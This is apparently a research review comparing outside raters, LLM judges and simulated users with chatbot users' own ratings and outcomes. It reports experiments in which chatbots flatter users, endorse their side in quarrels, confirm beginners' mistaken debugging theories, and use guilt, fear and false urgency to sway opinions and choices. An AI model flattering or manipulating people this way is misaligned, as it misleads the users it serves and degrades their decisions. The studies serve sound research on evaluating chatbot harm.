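All these scores treat the participant's answers as correct. The pilot also tested that assumption by accident, because rater 3 had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he tried to give the same answers again. He matched 80% of his yes-or-no answers and 60% of his choices between replies, compared with 73% and 64% when he predicted other people's. He repeated his answer about how clear his emotions had been, but not the one about how well the chatbot had fitted his needs.

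He was therefore no better at reproducing his own preferences between replies than at guessing a stranger's. This is one man and one conversation, so the percentages are rough, but they illustrate a limit on any score of this kind. Suppose that a user has a settled opinion on each yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e. If the mistakes on two occasions are independent, the user's two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

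self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An outsider who knew every settled opinion would match the recorded answers with probability 1 − e. Self-agreement of 80% implies that e is about 0.11, so this outsider would score 89%. For the choices between replies, self-agreement of 60% implies that e is about 0.28, so the outsider would score 72%, the same as rater 2. A company that expected a score of 100% would think rater 2 had misjudged more than a quarter of users' preferences, when much of the shortfall could be noise in the users' answers.

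The calculation depends on the settled opinion staying the same. If rater 3 changed his mind in the weeks between ratings, his first answers may have accurately recorded his opinion that day, and the ceiling would be higher. Someone like Mara could approve of a reply that evening and think badly of it a month later without being mistaken either time. A low agreement score doesn't show whether the user was careless, the user has learned something since, or an outsider misread the conversation.

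### Emotions that are not in the words

The best evidence from a larger sample of people labelling their own words comes from social media. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six human raters and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the raters shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

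Agreement with the posts' authors, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The average F1 score was 0.28 for the dissimilar raters, 0.32 for the similar raters and 0.40 for the language models. About 38% of the labels from both the models and the similar raters were right, but the models found half of the emotions the authors reported, while the similar raters found 29%. For at least half of the posts, the majority vote of the dissimilar raters included none of the author's emotions. This was partly because three people choosing from 28 options often don't reach a majority on any of them.

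Raters who shared the author's demographics did only slightly better. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The pilot in *AttuneBench* found no reliable advantage for raters who resembled the user, but it was too small to rule one out.

Raters of every kind did well on posts that named the feeling, with words such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the author's feeling depended on something outside the text. One author introduced a pet dove in two short, cheerful sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but nothing in it referred to love or the future. Replies taken from longer Reddit discussions were also hard to interpret without the rest of the thread.

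Some mismatches came from the authors' own labels. Many authors had marked a post as neutral although its wording was clearly emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were careless, but kept them because nobody else can verify what an author felt. The question also makes the comparison less clear, because authors marked the emotions "expressed in the post", which may differ from what they felt while writing it. Someone who writes a cheerful message on a terrible day could correctly label it as joy.

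### How satisfied was the user?

Satisfaction is closer to what companies collect through thumbs-up buttons. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations between paid participants and four older chatbots. Each participant role-played an assigned emotional situation and then rated the chatbot. New people then read the transcripts and rated them on the same questions, with three readers for each task.

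The readers' overall ratings of individual conversations correlated at 0.32 with the participants' own. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.58 when it was given detailed instructions. But in a trial that followed users for weeks, an LLM judge's ratings of the severity of users' problems correlated at only 0.35 with the users' own.

The human readers did poorly in large part because they disagreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement on the overall rating was only 0.11. If the study averaged its three readers' ratings, as is usual, the average would have a reliability of about 0.27, and its expected correlation with any other measure could be at most the square root of that, about 0.52. Against that limit, the readers' correlation of 0.32 is less weak than it looks. With more readers per conversation, it would probably have been closer to GPT-4's.

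But a larger panel of readers might not recover everything in the participants' ratings. Participants rated the chatbots differently depending on whether they were assigned a happy or an unhappy situation, while the readers' ratings showed no detectable difference. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the readers' and participants' averages had a correlation of 0.97 but a rank correlation of only 0.61, which is too low to distinguish from chance with so few averages. The higher figure could be due to a single chatbot, because the readers could reliably tell only one from the rest, and one very good or very bad chatbot is enough to push an ordinary correlation close to 1.

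The participants in that experiment were given scripted situations. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 people asked questions they wanted answered for their own purposes. No chatbot of the time was good enough, so 25 other people looked up the answers and posed as the automated system. The users scored each answer and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Outside raters, in groups of three, did the same while trying to put themselves in the user's place.

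The middle score of the three raters matched the user's exactly in 33% of conversations and 39% of single answers. Most mismatches were small. When the researchers merged the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", the match rates rose to 62% and 68%.

Chu and colleagues next had the raters review their disagreements and then discuss them. Chance-corrected agreement among the raters on whole conversations rose from below zero to 0.96, but their scores moved little closer to the user's, which they still matched exactly in fewer than two conversations in five. So a company that reports high agreement among well-trained raters, or trains clinicians like the psychiatrists in the previous section until they agree, has not shown that they are right about users.

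In 33 conversations the user's score and the raters' score differed by at least two grades. The user's was lower in 29 of these, so the raters missed dissatisfaction much more often than they saw it where there was none. Eight of these 29 users found the answers too short to be useful, and three found them too long. Two complained that the replies came too slowly, which a transcript doesn't show. One objected to an aggressive tone that the raters hadn't noticed. In one conversation, the user thought as poorly of the answer as the raters did but still gave it a high score.

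Outsiders' ratings can match users' own much more closely when the question is narrow. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to carry out assigned tasks. For half of the tasks they rated each response separately, and outside raters' scores correlated with theirs at 0.76. For the other half they rated the interaction so far, and the correlation fell to 0.36. Agreement among the raters also fell, from 0.94 to 0.26. Raters can see from the record whether Alexa set the requested timer, but people differ in how much an earlier failure still annoys them.

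The evidence on emotions and satisfaction shows a similar pattern. Outsiders are fairly good at identifying what a reply did, whether it met a definite request, and what feelings the user stated, but they are poor at identifying feelings the user left unstated, which of two competent replies the user preferred, and what impression a whole conversation left on the user. Only the *AttuneBench* participants were talking to chatbots about their own lives, so the pattern is less certain for someone in Mara's position than for someone looking up a fact or setting a timer.

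Neither these labels nor Mara's thumbs-up measures harm. Researchers also need to measure outcomes to find out whose rating predicts them better.

### Clients, observers and therapists

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have asked clients, therapists and outside observers to rate how empathic a therapist is, and compared the ratings with how the client fares. *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, pooled 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Empathy correlated at 0.28 with outcome. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately therapists perceived their clients. Clients' ratings were the best predictor, according to a summary on the mental-health website Mad in America.

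An earlier analysis by largely the same team, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, gives separate figures:

| Measure of empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the therapist's perception of the client | 0.08 | 5 |

Clients' ratings of empathy predicted outcomes better than observers' ratings did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and part of it may be artificial. Some of the outcomes were the client's own satisfaction or sense of progress, and a client pleased with therapy in general will tend to rate both empathy and progress highly. Observers also typically heard only two to five minutes of tape at a time, whereas the client had been through every session. On these figures, a trained outsider with a short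 recording is not much worse than the client at predicting how therapy will go, although client ratings leave about 90% of the variation in outcomes unexplained and observer ratings about 94%.

The therapist's rating was no better than the observer's, even though the therapist was in the room. Other treatment research also finds that taking part in a conversation doesn't reveal how the other person experiences it. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy correlated at just 0.12. Patients who rated it higher had lower anxiety after the consultation and greater satisfaction and emotional well-being, but the clinicians' ratings weren't associated with anxiety or satisfaction. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found no significant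 correlation between young clients' and therapists' views of their working relationship. It also found that the part of the clients' ratings specific to their own relationship with the therapist was significantly associated with outcome.

The weak result for accuracy suggests that an LLM judge could match users' emotion labels perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how they fare. In those studies, therapists guessed how clients would describe themselves, much as the raters in *AttuneBench* guessed what participants had felt, and the therapists' accuracy had little to do with whether clients improved. That result rests on only five effects, and *Is empathic accuracy enough?*, a study of 81 clients, found that clients rated sessions higher when the therapist had read their negative emotions correctly. But those ratings measure approval of a session, so they don't settle whether accuracy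 helps in the long run.

Observers also can't judge a conversation just by counting empathic phrases. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023) covers 43 samples in which researchers recorded whether therapists reflected clients' statements back to them, a technique that is easy to spot in a transcript. Use of the technique had virtually no relation to how well therapy worked. Timing, delivery and adjustment to the client appear to matter more. Many automated safety tests look for a particular kind of sentence, so they may be unreliable for the same reason.

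The correlations may not carry over to chatbots. Therapists meet the same client over many sessions, have professional duties, and can notice when a client is getting worse. A chatbot trained on user approval, unlike a therapist, is adjusted toward responses that users rate highly. It may learn to seem understanding without becoming more helpful, which would weaken the link between felt empathy and benefit. An average link with improvement also provides little information about the minority of people who get worse.

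The research design does carry over to chatbots. A study could have users and bystanders rate the same conversations, measure changes in the users' health or relationships some weeks later, and see which ratings predicted those changes.

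## Experiments with imagined users and real participants

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbot replies and measured, nearly always within the hour, how the replies changed their opinions, intentions and decisions. In several of these experiments, participants also said what they thought of the chatbot, so their approval can be compared with its effect on them.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

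In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot taking someone's side in a quarrel, both on people reading vignettes and on people chatting about their own lives.

The vignettes came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts where readers had condemned the poster's behaviour but GPT-4o had defended it. Each participant read one post, imagined having written it, and then read either GPT-4o's defence or a rewritten version saying the poster was in the wrong. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story. They also rated, as the poster, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve matters or change their behaviour.

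Study 2a also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Study 2b used only the neutral replies but told some participants that a person had written them. Neither the tone nor the supposed author detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants in Study 2b trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

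In Study 3, people talked to a live chatbot for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. To recruit them, the researchers asked 1,713 people whether they had been through something "very similar" to any of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business, and screened out 881 who had not. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

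The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and the critical version, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conflict | Supplied | Supplied | Participant's own |
| Exchange with the chatbot | One reply to read | One reply to read | Eight turns of live chat |
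| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply or replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every effect has the same direction in all three studies and is smallest in the live chats. Someone who had run only the vignettes would have correctly predicted that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace, but would have overestimated the effect in the live chats by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the measure and the vignette study used.

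Participants who imagined being users reacted more strongly than real users, but the design doesn't show that vantage point caused the difference, because other things changed too. Vignette participants read one finished reply, while live participants could argue back for eight turns. The vignettes described behaviour that a crowd had condemned, whereas the researchers arranged for the live conflicts to be ambiguous and fairly minor to avoid distressing anyone. The live participants were also recalling something that had already happened, so many had presumably made up their minds. The two vignette studies used much of the same material, yet they differed from each other by 0.52 points on feeling in the right, as much as Study 2b differed from the live chats.

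In a cleaner test, one person would talk to the chatbot about a real quarrel, and a second person would read the account and the conversation while imagining themselves in the first person's place. Any difference between their responses would then come from having lived through the quarrel or taken part in the chat.

The results hint that imagined and real users differed mainly after a critical reply. Cheng and colleagues report each effect both in points and as a percentage of the critical group's average, from which approximate averages can be calculated. After a sycophantic reply, participants in all three studies felt about equally in the right (5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 out of 7). After criticism, the vignette readers averaged 3.3 and 3.6, while the live participants averaged about 4.2. Apparently, people either accepted more readily that they had behaved badly in a story than in their own lives,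 or began the live chat surer of themselves.

Willingness to repair followed the opposite pattern. The averages after criticism were similar (5.2, 4.9 and 4.9), but after a sycophantic reply they were 3.7 and 3.9 for the vignettes and about 4.4 for the live chats. Someone who will see the other person again may want to repair the relationship even after hearing that they did nothing wrong. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, imagined users overstate this harm because they have no relationship to lose.

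These experiments compare people who imagined being the user with real participants. They don't show how well bystander raters would have done, because nobody asked the vignette readers whether the reply looked harmful. A bystander might notice that a reply discourages an apology and rate it lower, even if the same reply would have swayed them when they imagined being the user.

The experiments compare the effects of replies with how participants rated them. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. But when they wrote to the other person in the vignette, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. If ratings like these go into preference data, they reward the replies that made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault.

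Whether fewer apologies means more harm depends on who was at fault. In the vignettes, a crowd had at least judged the poster to be in the wrong. Nobody judged who was at fault in the live conflicts, and some of those participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so a chatbot that talked them out of a needless apology may have helped them. The lower average willingness to repair combines these cases with the harmful ones. It also measures only intention, and the researchers did not follow up to see who actually apologised. Longer trials are needed to find out how repeated flattery affects people over weeks.

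### Compared with whom?

All three experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot, which approved of the user, with a critical one, which disapproved. None included a neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as approval, and none had a group that didn't use a chatbot. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the sycophantic chatbot from that of the critical one.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin builds a wider objection on this. For people in a quarrel, the alternative to a flattering chatbot is mostly talking to a partner, friend or colleague, or brooding alone, rather than using a chatbot told to condemn them. A confidant may well be more sympathetic than the critical chatbot in the study, and perhaps more than the flattering one.

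The same objection applies to the headline figure from the study's first part, in which eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human replies came from strangers on Reddit and from professional advice columnists. On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned. Cheng and colleagues checked the forum's verdicts against those of online crowdworkers and still found the models sycophantic, but crowdworkers are also strangers, so the check doesn't answer Tappin's objection.

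Tappin argues that the size and even the direction of an effect depend on what the chatbot is compared with, not that sycophancy is harmless. One of his examples is an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after either conversation and did not fall after YouTube or solitary thought, so the chatbot looks useful compared with YouTube but no more useful than a stranger. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends.

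Even if Tappin's objection is right, a chatbot could still leave its user worse off than a more responsibly designed one would, which is enough for harm as Knox and colleagues define it. But a chatbot instructed to find every user's conduct morally unacceptable isn't responsibly designed. A fairer comparison would be with one that asks about the other person and takes a side only if the facts support it.

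*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT-5.5 with human advisers who were ordinary participants rather than Reddit users. The advisers got much the same instructions as the chatbot and chatted live with someone who had to decide how much money to give to charity. Using the classification prompts from Cheng and colleagues, 87% of the chatbot's conversations were classified as explicitly or implicitly affirming what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers' conversations.

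So the gap between chatbots and people isn't just a product of Reddit's taste for argument. But only 3% of the human advisers openly challenged the other person, and the rest of those who didn't affirm were neutral or off the point. The advisers also wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the chatbot, which gave them fewer chances to affirm. They were strangers too, so none of these studies measured how often a friend would have agreed.

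### Advice people liked and what they did with it

The charity experiment also tested whether the advice changed a decision about real money. Each participant entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide in advance how to split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the choice with the chatbot, some discussed it with a human adviser, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

Participants rated the chatbot much more highly than the human advisers, giving it an average of 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 5.82 for rationality, compared with 4.35 and 4.45. They also found its advice more convincing and reported that it had changed their minds slightly more. But they gave away about £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The estimated effect of the chatbot compared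 with no advice is fairly imprecise, since the data are compatible with participants giving anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more.

The effect was smaller than the ratings would suggest if taken as a sign of influence. Testing the chatbot on its own would also have been misleading. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to what each person already wanted, which would also explain why the advice had so little effect. Because keeping one's own lottery winnings isn't harmful, these results are evidence about influence but not about danger.

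In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured approval alongside accuracy, giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the "objective" persona to put accuracy first, stay respectful, and hold its ground unless the user offered new evidence. They told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions.

The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. All four scored 53–54% on ordinary knowledge questions, but their results diverged when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, as the second column of the table shows. Then 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 each wrote two emails, got feedback from one persona and revised their drafts. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without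 being told which persona had given the feedback.

| Persona | Correct after pressure | Discussions that changed the user's opinion rating | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

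On a five-point scale, people in the policy discussions rated the objective persona about 0.8 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The baseline and the two sycophantic personas got similar ratings. Users therefore rated the most accurate persona lowest, and rated a chatbot that ended up with the right answer less than one time in ten about as highly as the baseline.

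Although approval differed between the personas, they did not differ detectably in how often opinions changed or in the quality of the final emails. The objective persona seemed to leave more people less sure of their views, but the evidence for this weakened once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they had run. Becoming less sure about a contested policy could be either a good or a bad result.

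The study can't establish that people dislike accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policies that have no agreed answer, so participants could not show a preference for wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected only to the manner. The emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and another about a noisy neighbour, may have been too easy for good feedback to matter much.

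### When flattery does damage and nobody notices

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, to repair two small prediction programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varied order, with 10 to 15 minutes per program.

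Before using either chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and many of their ideas were mistaken. A hidden step with access to the solutions identified the mistaken beliefs in each question and passed them on. The sycophantic chatbot then supported those beliefs, while the other usually corrected them.

Bo and colleagues measured success by the F1 score of the repaired program, the same combination of precision and recall that the studies of emotion labels used:

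improvement = (F1 after the student's repairs − F1 at the start) / (F1 with all errors fixed − F1 at the start)

Students scored 0% if they fixed nothing and 100% if they fixed everything. They averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% is indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked equally mistaken questions of both chatbots and relied on them to a similar degree. But they spent about 47% of their working time following bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student received irrelevant code that was presented confidently, took it as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several turns trying to make it run.

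The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 12 of the 24 had noticed no difference, five mentioned only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something close to sycophancy. Some students who sensed a difference attributed it to their own questions. The students as a group still had some sense of how their work had gone, since they rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program more with it. A survey that asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would not have shown this.

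Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants' written comments described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In Study 2b, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw their adviser as more objective.

In the debugging experiment, outside judges did better than the users. Before recruiting the students, Bo and colleagues gave an LLM judge the solutions and had it compare the two chatbots' answers to 80 questions based on misconceptions. It rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23% of the time. A human expert who checked 15 of the questions favoured the less sycophantic chatbot even more strongly. These judges had the right answers and were not attached to a theory about the bug, both of which helped, but no equivalent list of solutions exists for Mara's family.

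The experiment probably shows a larger gap than exists between chatbots that people actually use. The researchers told one chatbot to agree with mistakes and gave the other a summary of the student's misconceptions, which an ordinary chatbot would have to work out for itself. They also encouraged students to start from their own theories, because in pilot tests the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". With 24 participants, the averages are imprecise, but the difference between the chatbots is too large to attribute to chance.

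### Manipulative wording and its effects

Outside judges might be able to estimate harm from a transcript alone if they can recognise wording that changes people's minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the link between such wording and changes of mind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They work at Google, which makes Gemini 3 Pro, the model they tested.

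Participants gave their initial view on a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two food supplements. Some then talked for at least five turns to the chatbot, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. One version also had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, while the other had an instruction not to deceive or invent information. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

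Afterwards, the researchers recorded whether participants had become more certain of a view they already leaned towards or had switched sides. They also gave participants the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided.

In the policy conversations, an LLM judge looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with explicit instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. A company that scored chatbots by their text would therefore have rated the first more than three times as manipulative as the second.

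On policy questions, both versions of the chatbot moved participants more than the cards did on three of the four measures, but there was no detectable difference between the two versions. Explicit instructions did make some difference on the other subjects, leading more people to harden their existing view about the investments and more to switch sides about the supplements. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the cues were responsible.

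Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. Participants were more likely to move in the chatbot's direction when it maligned some other group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These associations are exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Causation could also run the other way. A chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

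A rater who marks every appeal to fear as harmful is therefore using a poor guide to whether the reader changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues would still count those marks, because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as wrong whether or not it works. On that view, raters can find the harm of the attempt by reading the text. The text is still a poor guide to any harm caused by changing someone's mind, and even a measured change isn't always harmful, since some participants may have ended up with the investment that suited them better.

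### Medical advice with and without a person

The largest gap between the quality of a chatbot's answers and the results for its users comes from medicine. In a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek care. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the language models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

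*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) reports that participants with a model did no better than a control group without one at choosing where to go for care, and did worse at identifying conditions. Participants with a model left out relevant information when they described the case and had trouble using the suggestions they got back. An expert who read only the answers the models gave on their own would have found the right condition in nearly all of them, but could not have seen either problem.

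A model that performs well by itself does not necessarily help even professional users. The same paper mentions a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors reasoned through diagnoses. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly by itself.

The way a case is described can also change the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which some cases included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the chatbot far more likely to change how urgently it recommended care, mostly towards less urgent care. Standard written cases usually contain the facts a doctor would want but leave out this kind of reassurance from family and friends.

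The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were imagined users because they talked to a real chatbot about symptoms they did not have. Real patients might do better because they can look at a rash again or notice that the pain has moved. They may also be frightened, embarrassed or hoping for good news. The study establishes that testing these models without users greatly overstates how much they help people, but the 34.5% figure may not hold for people who are actually ill.

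Developers often have a second language model play the user, which costs less than recruiting people. Both the suicide-risk test that clinicians rated so consistently and the pressure test of the four personas did this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which a chatbot carries out requests for the user. The simulated users gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. The tasks were not medical, but these differences would matter to a doctor. Many of the simulated users also rated the chatbot more favourably than people did.

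Simulated users can change how the chatbot behaves as well as how it scores. Akbulut and colleagues generated simulated policy conversations alongside the real ones and found more manipulative cues in the simulated ones, probably because the simulated participants interacted differently. A test with simulated users could therefore raise false alarms about manipulation. It could also miss the harm that comes from people leaving things out, since a simulated Mara would probably have mentioned the sick leave in her first message.

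## Trials that follow users for weeks

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers took their last measurement within an hour of the conversation, before users could have experienced the effects of following the advice or grown tired of the chatbot. A few randomised trials kept measuring for days or weeks. Most of these also collected users' ratings or analysed the chats, which lets researchers compare how users fared with what they said at the time or what a reader would have found in the text.

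### Following a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 adults to nine groups and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The participants broadly matched the British population. In eight groups, they discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own. The chatbot's instructions about safety and about how concrete its advice should be varied across these groups, and in half of them it also had the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked to it about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back, said whether they had followed the advice and repeated the well-being questionnaires.

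A reader of the transcripts would have found very little harm. An LLM judge checked every message before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any message that the judge flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written. The trial therefore measured the effects of a filtered chatbot and can't show whether an unfiltered one would have hurt anybody.

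A rate per message also makes the risk to a person look smaller than it is. Without the filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one potentially harmful message in their single conversation. Suppose that someone has a conversation like this every day for 30 days, and that the risk is the same each day and independent of the day before. The chance of receiving at least one such message is then

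1 − (1 − 0.0096)³⁰ ≈ 0.25

or one in four. In practice, harmful messages probably cluster among people with particular problems, so most users would face a lower risk and a few a much higher one.

The 0.09% also depends on the judge's accuracy. Luettgau and colleagues trained the judge on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors, whose chance-corrected agreement was only 0.11 to 0.35, about as poor as that of the psychiatrists who scored mental-health replies. The researchers discarded the least consistent experts' ratings and the examples on which experts still disagreed widely. The judge was then 96% accurate at separating safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but the test excluded advice in the middle of the scale. Because the researchers checked only flagged messages by hand, the 0.09% excludes any harmful advice the judge missed.

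Another LLM judge rated the severity of each person's problem from the transcript. Its ratings correlated at only 0.35 with the participants' own, so it would often have misidentified who had the most serious problems. People with serious problems were not much more careful with the advice, and 62% of those who called their problem very severe said they had followed it.

Overall, 75.6% of participants who discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about a hobby. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The safety instructions had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or how often the chatbot produced harmful messages.

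Following the advice did not leave people better off than talking about a hobby. Right after the conversation, participants who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues attribute the gap partly to improved mood from talking about hobbies. The gap had disappeared by the follow-up, so a study that stopped after the conversation would have wrongly suggested harm.

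Asking users whether the advice helped would have produced the opposite mistake. Participants who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and their well-being scores also rose more. People who followed advice about a hobby showed the same pattern, so this difference does not prove that the advice works, though a company could present it that way. Some people were probably already ready to make changes, or eager to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and would have reported an improvement either way.

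About 6–8% of participants moved into the clinical range on a short test of depression or anxiety, or got worse by at least two points. The rate was similar in all nine groups, including the hobby group. Without that comparison, it would look like an alarming rate of harm from chatbots. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the margin of error on the difference between it and the other groups is roughly three percentage points either way. A rise from 7% to 9% would probably have gone undetected. The hobby group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have fared without one.

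For a single filtered conversation, the outside judgment that the advice was mostly harmless fits what happened to participants. Participants' own opinions of the advice's benefits were less reliable.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Repeated use can change how people respond to the same behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was, meaning how much it claimed to have feelings and experiences, shared supposedly personal details and expressed interest in the user.

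The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth without written instructions. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that accompanies relationship-seeking replies, and added or subtracted a fixed amount of it while the model was writing. This produced five versions, from very cold to very warm. Each participant used the same version all month and discussed either emotional topics or British politics. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

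The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the month-long trial. The first seven rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How likeable it was, average over the month | +5.4 |
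| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, asked weekly | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 (no detectable difference) |

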